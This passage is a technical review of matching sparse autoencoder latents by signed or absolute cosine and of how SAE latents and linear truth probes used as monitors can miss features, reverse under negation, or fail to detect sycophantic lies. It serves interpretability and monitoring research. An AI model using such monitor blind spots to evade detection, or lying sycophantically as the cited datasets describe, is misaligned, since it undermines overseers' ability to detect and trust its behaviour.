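For an opposite-polarity pair, matching by signed cosine gives the correct assignment, while absolute cosine scores both possible assignments equally. With m such pairs on perpendicular axes, absolute cosine leaves 2ᵐ assignments tied (1,024 for ten pairs), only one of which is correct.

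When the pairs are only nearly opposite, matching by absolute cosine can even select the wrong assignment. Suppose the latents lie in a plane, at 0° and 170° in the first dictionary and at −8° and 178° in the second. In the correct assignment, each latent is 8° from its partner, so the cosines sum to 1.981. In the swapped assignment, each is 178° from its partner, so the cosines sum to −1.999 but their absolute values sum to 1.999.

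Absolute cosine can also hide a missing latent. If the first SAE has latents for u and −u but the second has only u, −u is still matched to u with an absolute cosine of 1. The same problem can affect tests with known features. Song and colleagues generated synthetic data in 8 dimensions from 16 features that could take positive or negative values, and a TopK SAE with 16 latents scored about 0.97 on recovering them. A non-negative latent can represent only the positive or only the negative values of such a feature, but absolute cosine would still count the feature as fully recovered.

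### From cosines to matches

Any matching method starts by scoring every latent in one dictionary against every latent in the other. The greedy method then pairs each latent in the first dictionary with its highest-scoring partner in the second. Several latents can end up with the same partner, and the result depends on which dictionary comes first.

One-to-one assignment instead gives each latent its own partner and chooses the pairs that maximise the total score. The Hungarian algorithm finds this optimum efficiently. Suppose the cosines are:

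| | Latent B1 | Latent B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Latent A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The greedy method matches both A1 and A2 to B1. One-to-one assignment chooses A1–B2 and A2–B1, which total 1.65, over A1–B1 and A2–B2, which total 1.10. This gives A2 a good match but pairs A1 with B2 instead of its best match, B1. When the dictionaries are the same size, one-to-one assignment also gives every latent a partner, however poor, so researchers still need a threshold for what counts as a match.

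Most studies use a cosine similarity of 0.7 as the threshold for a match. Bussmann and Leask chose it in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, where they compared an SAE of 1,536 latents with one of 768, both trained on GPT-2 small. They added latents from the larger SAE to the smaller SAE one at a time. Of the 657 latents whose highest cosine with any latent in the smaller SAE was at most 0.7, 628 reduced the reconstruction error. Of the other 879, 598 increased it, presumably because the smaller SAE already represented most of what they added. They call the threshold somewhat arbitrary. It is also loose. Vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are 46° apart, so two latents that both match a third can be at right angles to each other.

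It also matters whether latents are matched by their encoder or decoder vectors, because the two can differ considerably. In an SAE for a one-layer model, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder vector but widely scattered decoder vectors. A second SAE with a different random initialization had the same shared encoder direction. Matching the two SAEs by encoder would therefore give thousands of rare latents a match with high cosine similarity, even though almost any other rare latent would match equally well.

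Researchers can also ignore the vectors and correlate firing strengths on the same tokens. For similar latents, Bussmann and Leask found that activation similarity agreed well with decoder cosine, which takes much less compute. Correlation also handles polarity correctly in non-negative SAEs, because latents for opposite halves of an axis never fire together, so they can't have a positive correlation. But researchers must keep the correlation's sign, since dense opposites can have a strongly negative correlation, such as −0.47 for the two halves of a normally distributed quantity split at its mean. For signed latents, the absolute value is appropriate because a correlation of −1 can mean the same latent with its sign reversed.

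### How much do two training runs share?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and learned to reconstruct the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. All were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

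Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on encoder vectors and once on decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs chose the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. In the conference version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2026) specify the objective as the total signed cosine, so swapping u and −u would lower it.

Two SAEs trained from different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Wider SAEs and SAEs with more active latents overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so a readable description is no evidence that a latent will reappear under another seed.

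Song and colleagues reply that much higher consistency is achievable, and report a score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. Their score is an average absolute decoder cosine, whereas 42% is the share of latents that pass a strict test on both encoder and decoder, so the two results contradict each other less than they seem to. If 70% of latents had a partner with a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had one with 0.45, the average would be 0.80 even though almost a third had no real match.

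Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Using the greedy method with signed decoder cosines and a threshold of 0.7, they found that a latent reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure partly because the encoders didn't have to match, although the model, layer and dictionary size also differed. Switching to one-to-one assignment hardly changed which latents had a match.

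They call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results depended on how the SAE enforces sparsity:

| SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

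Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and few latents were stable. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* shows why such baselines are needed. With limited training, SAEs could look fully trained when judged by reconstruction, while the similarity between their decoders was within 1.5% of the similarity between random dictionaries.

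A latent without a match may still represent something that both SAEs found. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that the unstable latents of one SAE span much the same subspace as those of another. They reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every SAE, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE divided up the plane differently. Here, comparing the subspaces is more informative than forcing a match between individual latents.

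### The most important latents

Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents contribute most to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs for each of ten language models and ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one from the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if its highest signed decoder cosine with any latent in another SAE was at least 0.7. At the very top of the ranking, they found the opposite of what Gerasimov and colleagues reported.

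| Model | All latents shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50 shared, main direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |

The findings are compatible because importance and reproducibility have a weak positive correlation over the whole dictionary. Only the top ranks are unusual, because a single direction dominates the variance in many models. For the last column, Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training the SAE, then added it back to the reconstruction.

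A TopK SAE can represent a single direction in infinitely many ways. Let v be the dominant direction and u a direction perpendicular to it. The unit vectors ½v + 0.87u and ½v − 0.87u add up to v, so the SAE can reconstruct an activation of 3v by firing both with strength 3. Another SAE can replace u with u′, a direction perpendicular to both v and u. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly, but no latent in one has a cosine above 0.25 with any latent in the other. To reconstruct −3v as well, each SAE needs the opposites of its two vectors, which makes two antipodal pairs.

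Absolute cosine would not recover these matches, because the vectors point along different axes. An L1 penalty helps. The two latents above have a total firing strength of 6, while one latent along v would need only 3, so the penalty favours v and −v. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the shared portion of the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

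### Does the partner do the same job?

Two latents with a high decoder cosine may still fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tests this by removing a latent's contribution, separately removing its partner's, and comparing the two effects. At the layer where the SAE operates, the squared difference between the two contributions, relative to the squared size of the first, is

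error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' firing strengths across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall sizes. The formula also shows what a wrong sign does. With r = 1:

| Pair | c | ρ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, same firing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same direction, partly different firing | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Opposite non-negative latents that never fire together | −1 | 0 | 2 |
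| One signed latent and its reversed copy | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Removing nothing would give an error of 1. Removing the antipodal partner of a non-negative latent is worse, because it leaves the feature in place and also disturbs other inputs. For a signed latent, the two minus signs cancel, so the reversed copy is a perfect substitute.

Li applied the full test to two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and compared the effects on the models' final outputs. A pair passed if the error at the final output was at most 0.25. Li matched features one-to-one by signed decoder cosine and tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or gave the second SAE random decoder vectors. The pass rates may be low partly because each SAE trained on only 4,000 images. A rule that required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder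 cosine of at least 0.71 predicted the outcome correctly for at least 96.6% of pairs in every setting, so a decoder cosine threshold of 0.7 was far too low for transferring an intervention.

Close matches can transfer well in language models too. Delisle and Tan edited five latents in Pythia-1.4B to change whether the model preferred "is" or "are", after excluding latents aligned with the dominant direction. The edit succeeded in 31.9% of cases, and the success rate was the same when they replaced the five latents with their signed best matches from another SAE (average cosine 0.96).

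### The unmeasured cost of ignoring sign

Most of these studies keep the sign:

| Study | What differs between the SAEs | Matching method | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and Leask | Width | Greedy | Signed |
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | One-to-one | Signed |
| Song and colleagues | Seed | One-to-one | Absolute |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed | Greedy | Signed |
| Li | Seed | One-to-one | Signed |
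| Delisle and Tan | Seed | Greedy | Signed |

No one seems to have published a comparison of signed and absolute matching on the same non-negative SAEs, so nobody knows how many matches change when the sign is dropped. The effect on an average score is probably small. Taking absolute values doubles the number of chances for an accidental match, but for 32,768 random vectors in 768 dimensions, this raises the expected best cosine by only about 0.005, from about 0.15. Nearly antipodal latents also seem rare, making up about 0.1% of one large SAE for GPT-4.

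The effect on individual latents could be much larger. Near-perfect antipodal pairs consist mostly of dense latents, so swapping the members of even a few pairs would mislabel latents that are active in almost every text. A monitor built on a swapped latent could then fail to detect the feature it is meant to track. Running the assignment with both scores and counting the latents that change partners would measure this effect with little extra work.

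### Different layers and different models

Raw decoder cosines are unreliable for matching features between separately trained models. *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that two transformers trained on the same task from different seeds have residual streams that appear to differ by a random rotation, and that an SAE trained on one fails on the activations of the other. If the models have different widths, the cosine is undefined.

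As an extreme case, suppose the second model's activations are exactly those of the first multiplied by −1. Every latent's true counterpart then has a signed cosine of −1, so signed matching would pair u with the latent for the opposite feature. Absolute cosine wouldn't help, because it doesn't distinguish the true counterpart from that latent.

A map between the models solves this if researchers fit it to paired activations. They run both models on the same text and find the matrix M that minimises the squared distance between Mx and y, where x and y are the two models' activations for the same token. They then compare Mdᵢ with the second SAE's decoder vectors by signed cosine. If the second model's activations were exactly the negatives of the first's, M would be −1 times the identity matrix, and applying it would restore the correct signs. Aligning the two models' principal components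 without paired activations isn't enough, because the sign of each component is arbitrary.

Features can be matched without a map between models by correlating how strongly they fire on the same text. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) matches latents from different language models this way. In non-negative SAEs, the text a latent fires on determines its polarity, so the models' coordinates don't matter.

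Layers of one model are an intermediate case, since each layer adds to the same residual stream. Decoder cosines between neighbouring layers therefore carry some information, but they can also reflect how the SAEs were initialized. Balagansky and colleagues matched latents between adjacent layers in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all of these SAEs began from the same random seed, and warn that the good matches probably depend on this. Li reports that Cao and colleagues match latents across layers by optimal transport, which is related to one-to-one assignment, and check each match by replacing one latent with the other. A replacement with the wrong polarity should fail this check.

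Joint training avoids the need for matching. Li describes how Thasarathan and colleagues trained a single SAE on several vision models, so that a shared set of firing strengths links the models' features. Similarly, a crosscoder's encoder reads the activations of two models or layers together, and each latent has one firing strength but a separate decoder vector for each input. If the firing strengths are non-negative, the polarities can't be mixed up, because the same firing strength scales both vectors. The two vectors may point in opposite directions in raw coordinates without representing opposite features, as they would in the example where one model's activations are −1 times the other's.

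Crosscoders still depend on the seed. Delisle and Tan trained them on four pairs of inputs from Pythia-1.4B, with three seeds for each. They compared crosscoders trained on the same inputs by the signed cosine of their decoder vectors, which is valid because the coordinates are the same. The table shows how many of the 50 latents most important for reconstruction had a match in another seed:

| Inputs | Standard | Main direction removed from each input |
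|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of layer 12 | 2.7% | 91.3% |
| Layer 12 and a copy with its main direction doubled | 3.7% | 83.0% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 93.0% |
| Layer 12 at training step 71,000 and at the end | 2.7% | 93.0% |

Without this correction, 60–73% of all latents had a match, so the problem again mainly affected the most important ones. Removing a random direction instead made almost no difference. But all four pairs came from one model, so they don't show how crosscoders for two separately trained models would behave.

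Researchers also use crosscoders to look for features that exist in only one of two models, but the result depends on the training penalty. Comparing layers 12 and 16, Delisle and Tan found no latents exclusive to one layer when they used TopK or penalised the joint length of the two decoder vectors. When they penalised the two lengths separately, up to 21% of latents were exclusive to layer 16, but about 2,700 latents fired on each token. With a stronger penalty that left about 63 active, the share fell to 1%.

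## What can a probe or a monitor miss?

A monitor checks a model's activations for a feature and raises an alarm when the feature appears. It can use either an SAE latent or a linear probe. The direction of either one can lie almost exactly on the feature's axis and the monitor can still miss the feature, because the alarm also depends on which way the direction points along that axis.

### A near-perfect match that never fires

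The clearest demonstration comes from *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Mohamed Abdessalem Bal's July 2026 audit. Bal trained a toy model like that of Elhage and colleagues to store 32 features in 8 dimensions. Each feature was absent 95% of the time, and the loss weighted some features more heavily than others. The model dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations.

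Bal matched each feature to the latent whose decoder vector had the highest absolute cosine with it, and counted the feature as recovered if that cosine was at least 0.90. Each matched latent then went through three tests:

- **Firing:** How often does the latent fire on 500 inputs that contain only this feature?
- **Ablation:** If we set the latent to zero on those inputs, how much does the feature's output fall, compared with the average change in the other outputs? Bal calls this ratio specificity.
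- **Steering:** If we force the latent on when the feature is absent, using the sign of the match, how much does the feature's output rise, compared with the average change in the others?

Latent 78 matched feature 8 with an absolute cosine of 0.9997, but the two vectors pointed in opposite directions. The latent did not fire on any of the 500 inputs, so setting it to zero changed nothing. Latent 78 was also the best match for feature 1, which the toy model had placed opposite feature 8 (the cosine between the two features was −0.9998). It fired on every input that contained feature 1, with an ablation specificity of 535.

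A monitor that used latent 78 to detect feature 8 would always miss it and would raise a false alarm whenever feature 1 was present. The absolute cosine would not reveal this problem.

### Reading and writing

But when Bal steered by forcing latent 78 to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. Bal therefore calls a latent read-inert for a feature if it never fires when the feature is present, and write-inert if steering along it does not change the feature. Latent 78 is read-inert for feature 8 but not write-inert.

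Steering bypasses the ReLU, so forcing the latent to −1 subtracts its decoder vector, which adds a vector pointing almost exactly along feature 8. A successful steering test is therefore no evidence that a latent will work as a monitor.

In principle, a latent's encoder vector could also detect the feature while its decoder vector points in a different direction. The latent would then be write-inert for that feature without being read-inert.

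A latent can fail to fire for reasons other than a wrong sign. In a TopK SAE, it also fails to fire when K other latents have larger values. Bal found this mainly in a poorly trained SAE. Another cause is feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire because a more specific latent has taken over part of its role. Chanin and colleagues found this in SAEs for language models. The firing test detects all three problems and needs only one pass of the encoder over suitable examples.

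### Was there a better latent for feature 8?

Bal concludes that the SAE learned a single latent for the shared axis, and that better training could not remove the problem. The published results do not establish this, because Bal does not report searching for a second latent that points the right way, and matching by absolute cosine could easily have missed one.

Suppose feature 1 lies at 0° and feature 8 at 180°, and the SAE has one latent for each, at 1° and 182°:

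| | Latent at 1° | Latent at 182° |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (0°) | +0.9998 | −0.9994 |
| Feature 8 (180°) | −0.9998 | +0.9994 |

Signed matching gives each feature its own latent. Absolute matching assigns both features to the latent at 1°, because that latent is slightly closer to the axis. As in the audit, feature 8 then appears to have a near-perfect match that never fires for it, even though the dictionary contains another latent that detects it.

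There is reason to suspect that such a latent exists. The SAE had 128 latents for 22 well-represented features, and in Dorrell's analysis an SAE with spare latents uses one for each half of an axis that contains data.

The reconstruction error also seems too low for an SAE that misses feature 8. Suppose a feature is present 5% of the time, with a value between 0 and 1 and a vector of length one. Missing it completely adds about 0.05 × 1/3 = 0.017 to the squared error. In the original training runs, the total error of the better type of SAE averaged only 0.011, assuming that Bal summed it over dimensions as in the training loss. So the SAE must have represented feature 8, either with one correctly signed latent or with a combination of several others.

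The last reason comes from features 2 and 4, which also point in nearly opposite directions in the toy model. In the better SAE, both had a matched latent that fired. A single non-negative latent would normally fire for only one of them, so this SAE probably learned two latents for that axis.

A signed search would settle the question: one would find the latent with the highest positive cosine similarity to feature 8 and check whether it fires. This would be easy because Bal's code is public and reproduces the toy results in about three minutes. If the latent worked, the fault would lie in the matching method, not in the SAE.

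### How often it happens

Bal compared a better SAE, with four active latents per input, with a poorer one that had 13:

| | Better SAE | Poorer SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Of these, features whose latent never fired | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |

All five failures involved antipodal pairs. But Bal trained both SAEs on the same toy model, and two of the pairs appear in both, so the five cases come from three pairs of features. These cases show that the problem can occur, but there are too few to estimate how common it is.

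The abstract gives a much higher figure, that up to 77% of features above the 0.90 threshold have an inert latent. This comes from an earlier run of the poorer SAE, in which 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired. However, only about 11% of the features in that SAE, or roughly 2 of 22, passed the threshold, and Bal names only one of the 17 as having passed, with a cosine of 0.92. Most of those 17 latents were therefore poor matches, so it is not surprising that they never fired. The comparable figure from the later run is 17%. The number of recovered features also rose from about 2 to 18 between the runs, so results for the poorer SAE are unstable.

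Bal also audited a published SAE for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Nobody knows the model's true feature directions, so for each of 83 concepts Bal wrote eight prompts with the concept and eight without it, and used the difference between their average activations as the concept's direction. Only seven concepts had a latent whose absolute cosine with that direction was at least 0.5, a lower threshold than in the toy model. One of the seven latents never fired on its concept. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of such silent latents runs from below 1% to almost 60%. Bal doesn't report whether the silent latent's cosine was negative.

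One latent was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with positive cosines for some and negative ones for others. Bal suggests that the dictionary may have too few separate directions, but also leaves open the possibility that the estimated concept directions are inaccurate. With only 16 prompts per concept, several of the estimated directions could share a component unrelated to the concepts.

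### Watching both ends of an axis

Sometimes a monitor must detect both ends of an axis, as when a pressure can be too high or too low. A signed latent should suit this task, and Wieciech and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data from 1,024 sensors. They trained SAEs on normal readings, which were random noise, then shifted new readings up or down along 128 chosen directions. They set the thresholds so that 1% of normal readings would trigger a false alarm.

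The signed SAE detected at least 99.8% of the shifts in each direction. Non-negative SAEs did little better than the 1% false alarm rate.

However, the 128 directions came from a signed SAE trained on the same normal data. Wieciech and colleagues chose the latents whose signals varied most, and scaled the shifts so that each changed its latent's signal by about the same amount. When they used random directions or principal components instead, every type of SAE, including the signed one, detected only about 1–2% of the shifts. Shifting a single sensor gave the same result. The test shows that a signed latent can detect movement both ways along its own axis, but not that a signed SAE is better at finding anomalies it has no latent for.

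An ordinary latent also contains information about both ends of its axis until the activation function removes negative values. Before that step, the value eᵢ · x + bᵢ can be negative, and for latent 78 it should be strongly negative when feature 8 is present. A monitor that read this value instead of the latent's output could detect both features.

A linear probe works this way by default. Its score, w · x + b, has no ReLU, so it can rise or fall without limit. But many monitors raise an alarm only when the score is high, which discards one side again. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we can accept false alarms on 1% of normal inputs:

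| Alarm rule | Detects a shift of +4 | Detects a shift of −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 2.33 | 95% | Almost never |
| Score above 2.58 or below −2.58 | 92% | 92% |

Watching both sides requires a slightly higher threshold, which lowers the detection rate by three percentage points on the side that the simpler rule already covered. This is worthwhile only if very low scores also indicate something worth detecting. If the probe detects requests for malware, a very low score may just mean that the request is for something harmless, such as a recipe.

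### Probes that learn without labels

A probe trained on labelled examples gets its sign from the labels. Methods that use no labels can find an axis but can't determine which end is which. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known of these methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), to find what a model represents as true.

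CCS uses pairs of statements that can't both be true, such as "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals". The probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) writes out the training loss:

loss = average of ( (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)² )

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second pushes one of them towards 0, so that the probe can't output 0.5 every time.

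Suppose a probe gives the cat statements probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The first term of the loss is 0 and the second is 0.01. A probe that gives them 0.1 and 0.9 has the same loss, although it treats the false statement as true. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ in every pair never changes the loss, so the loss can't distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks falsehood. For a linear probe without a constant term, reversing w turns each probability p into 1 − p, which swaps the two probabilities in any pair that adds up to 1.

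Burns and colleagues found that taking the top principal component of the same kind of data often works about as well. The sign of that component is just as arbitrary.

Researchers usually resolve the sign ambiguity with labels. According to *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), CCS trains without labels, but researchers use them to calculate its accuracy. If they choose whichever sign fits the test labels better, the accuracy can't fall below 50%, so they can't use it to detect a reversed probe. Burns and colleagues also describe a way to use conjunctions to set the sign without labels. This is plausible because "A and B" is true only if both parts are, so most random conjunctions should fall on the false side.

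Setting the sign takes very few labels. If a probe separates true from false statements with 90% accuracy, a single labelled example gives the right sign 90% of the time, and a majority vote of five gives it 99% of the time. But labels can't help if CCS has found the wrong property. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out that any property with two opposite values, not just truth, should satisfy the same consistency condition.

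### Truth directions and negation

Even a sign learned from labels may be right only for the kind of text the labels came from. Negation is the standard example. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023 that probes trained to recognise true statements failed on statements containing "not".

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) examined how Llama 2 models represent simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction from false to true statements was roughly opposite to that for negated statements. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they were aligned. Model size had a similar effect. For "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the directions were opposite in the 13B model but aligned in the 70B model.

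Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models and earlier layers represent something simpler than truth, such as whether two words are closely associated. A probe that has learned association will correctly label statements like "Paris is in France" as true, but it will also label negations like "Paris is not in France" as true, because "Paris" and "France" are just as closely associated there.

In Llama 2 70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability also reversed, from 0.85 for the city statements to −0.63 for their negations. Probes trained only to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets with such a negative correlation.

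Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. One, t_G, represents truth in general. The other, t_P, points towards truth for affirmative statements and away from it for negated ones. If they are perpendicular unit vectors with strengths g and p, the directions from false to true are

affirmative: g t_G + p t_P

negated: g t_G − p t_P

and their cosine is

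(g² − p²) / (g² + p²)

This is the same formula as for two opposites with a shared part. If p is three times g, the cosine is −0.8, and a probe trained on affirmative statements will tend to give reversed answers on negated ones. If p and g are equal, the cosine is 0 and the probe will be close to chance. If g is three times p, the cosine is +0.8 and the probe should still work. Marks and Tegmark saw the directions go from opposite to perpendicular to aligned, which is what we would expect if g grew relative to p from layer to layer.

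Training on both kinds of statement lets a probe separate the two directions. Marks and Tegmark found that this improved generalisation to other datasets. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, a classifier built on the two directions detected 95% of lies in realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for an ordinary probe and 73% for CCS.

### The layer matters

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is perfect separation with the sign reversed.

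Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on other affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. Someone who tested only on affirmative statements couldn't tell a layer 6 probe, which reverses on negated statements, from a middle-layer probe.

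At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth, and t_G for about 0.1. If we treat these shares as p² and g², the formula gives a cosine of about −0.58 between the affirmative and negated directions. The reversal was almost complete even though this cosine is far from −1. A moderately negative cosine is enough for such a reversal if true and false statements are well separated compared with the other variation along the probe. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the shares were about equal. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of its truth directions.

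*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes on increasingly capable Llama models to test the hypothesis that failures under negation depend more on the model than on the type of probe.

When a probe's output reverses under negation, the model may still represent whether the negated statement is true. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that probes could decode the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model tested. Several base models used this information poorly in their own answers, and post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, fixed those answers.

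But negation is still difficult for language models themselves. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the recent models tested gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases.

### Reversal on other kinds of data

Probes can also reverse without negation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with several kinds of true and false statements. In one dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a false statement met the user's expectation and a true one counted as a lie. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth datasets.

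Much of this reversal probably comes from the labels. The statements labelled honest were the false ones, so a probe that picked up ordinary truth would have learned it with the wrong sign. Reversing the probe would raise its AUROC to 0.72. A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best single probe, so one direction can work for all of them.

Flipping a probe's sign doesn't always help. In another dataset, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on ordinary truth datasets detected these sycophantic lies at close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Reversing the probes would only change that to about 0.45, because their axis barely separates these lies from truthful answers.

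Laubrock gives a more practical example, detecting AI-written text. Fine-tuning a model on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts improved its judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. On the chats, its answers followed those of a probe trained on news. The signs that suggest AI writing in a newspaper may therefore suggest human writing in a chat.

The ordinary cosine between two probes is a poor guide to such reversals, because it gives equal weight to directions in which the new data hardly vary. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, instead compare a probe u with a probe v trained on the new data by

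uᵀΣv / ( √(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv) )

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the new activations. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. Across three models and 24 datasets, a straight line through this measure explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC. For ordinary cosine, the figure ranged from 6% to 72%.

The sign of the measure matters. Near the middle of its range, the AUROC is roughly 0.5 plus 0.56 times the measure, so a value of −0.39 predicts an AUROC of 0.28. Without the minus sign, the prediction would be 0.72, and a reversed probe would look useful. The measure helps explain why a probe fails, but it can't replace a test, because training v requires labelled examples of the new data, and anyone who has those can measure the first probe's AUROC on them.

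## Which similarity measure and sign convention fit which task?

Every similarity measure discards some information, so the right choice depends on which information the task doesn't need. The table compares six kinds of measure for the latents of a non-negative SAE, unless otherwise noted.

| Measure | What it ignores | What it confuses | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed cosine of decoder vectors | When the latents fire | Contrasts that share a large part with near-synonyms | Finding duplicates (top of the ranking) and opposites (bottom); matching SAEs trained on the same activations |
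| Absolute or squared cosine | The sign | Opposites with duplicates | Grouping by axis; matching signed latents |
| Encoder–decoder product | The sign that the two cosines share | Opposites with duplicates | Confirming that two latents form a close pair |
| Activation correlation | What the latents write | Sparse opposites with unrelated latents | Matching across models; monitoring, if a label replaces one of the latents |
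| Centred or whitened cosine | The part that all the vectors share | Any two classes with opposites, if the mean comes from those two classes | Finding contrasts between concepts in activations or embeddings |
| Intervention effects | What makes the latent fire, if the test is steering | General disruption with a real effect, if the pushes are too large | Steering; ablation also tests a monitor |

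Replacing cosine similarity with a similar formula rarely helps. Parupudi found that cosine, the angle between two vectors and the correlation between their coordinates ranked sentence pairs almost identically. The three measures' scores never differed by more than 0.0002 on any of the 19 models and seven datasets.

Absolute cosine discards no useful information when the sign of one vector is arbitrary, as when Sun and colleagues compared latents with the first principal component. They also used it to compare every decoder vector with the SAE's constant vector c, and found a group of dense latents close to c's axis. Here the sign would have been informative, because it determines whether a latent adds to c or cancels part of it.

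The sign of a vector matters for some interventions and not others. Steering adds the vector, so reversing its sign steers in the opposite direction. Removing everything along the vector's line has the same effect whichever way the vector points. When Sun and colleagues removed the information along a decoder vector from the residual stream, they tested only one latent from each antipodal pair to avoid redundancy.

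### A dictionary of five vectors

Suppose a dictionary contains the unit vector q = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and four others. The first coordinate represents something many of the vectors have in common, and the second distinguishes opposites by its sign. If q stands for "hot", (0.8, −0.6, 0) could stand for "cold", with the first coordinate representing temperature in general.

| Vector | Relation to q | Signed cosine | Absolute cosine | Centred cosine |
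|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.48, 0.36) | Near-duplicate | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| (−0.8, −0.6, 0) | Antipode | −1 | 1 | −0.35 |
| (0.8, −0.6, 0) | Contrast with a shared part | 0.28 | 0.28 | −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | Unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the last column, we assume these vectors belong to a larger set with mean (0.8, 0, 0) and subtract that mean from each. This turns "hot" into (0, 0.6, 0) and "cold" into (0, −0.6, 0), which are exact opposites.

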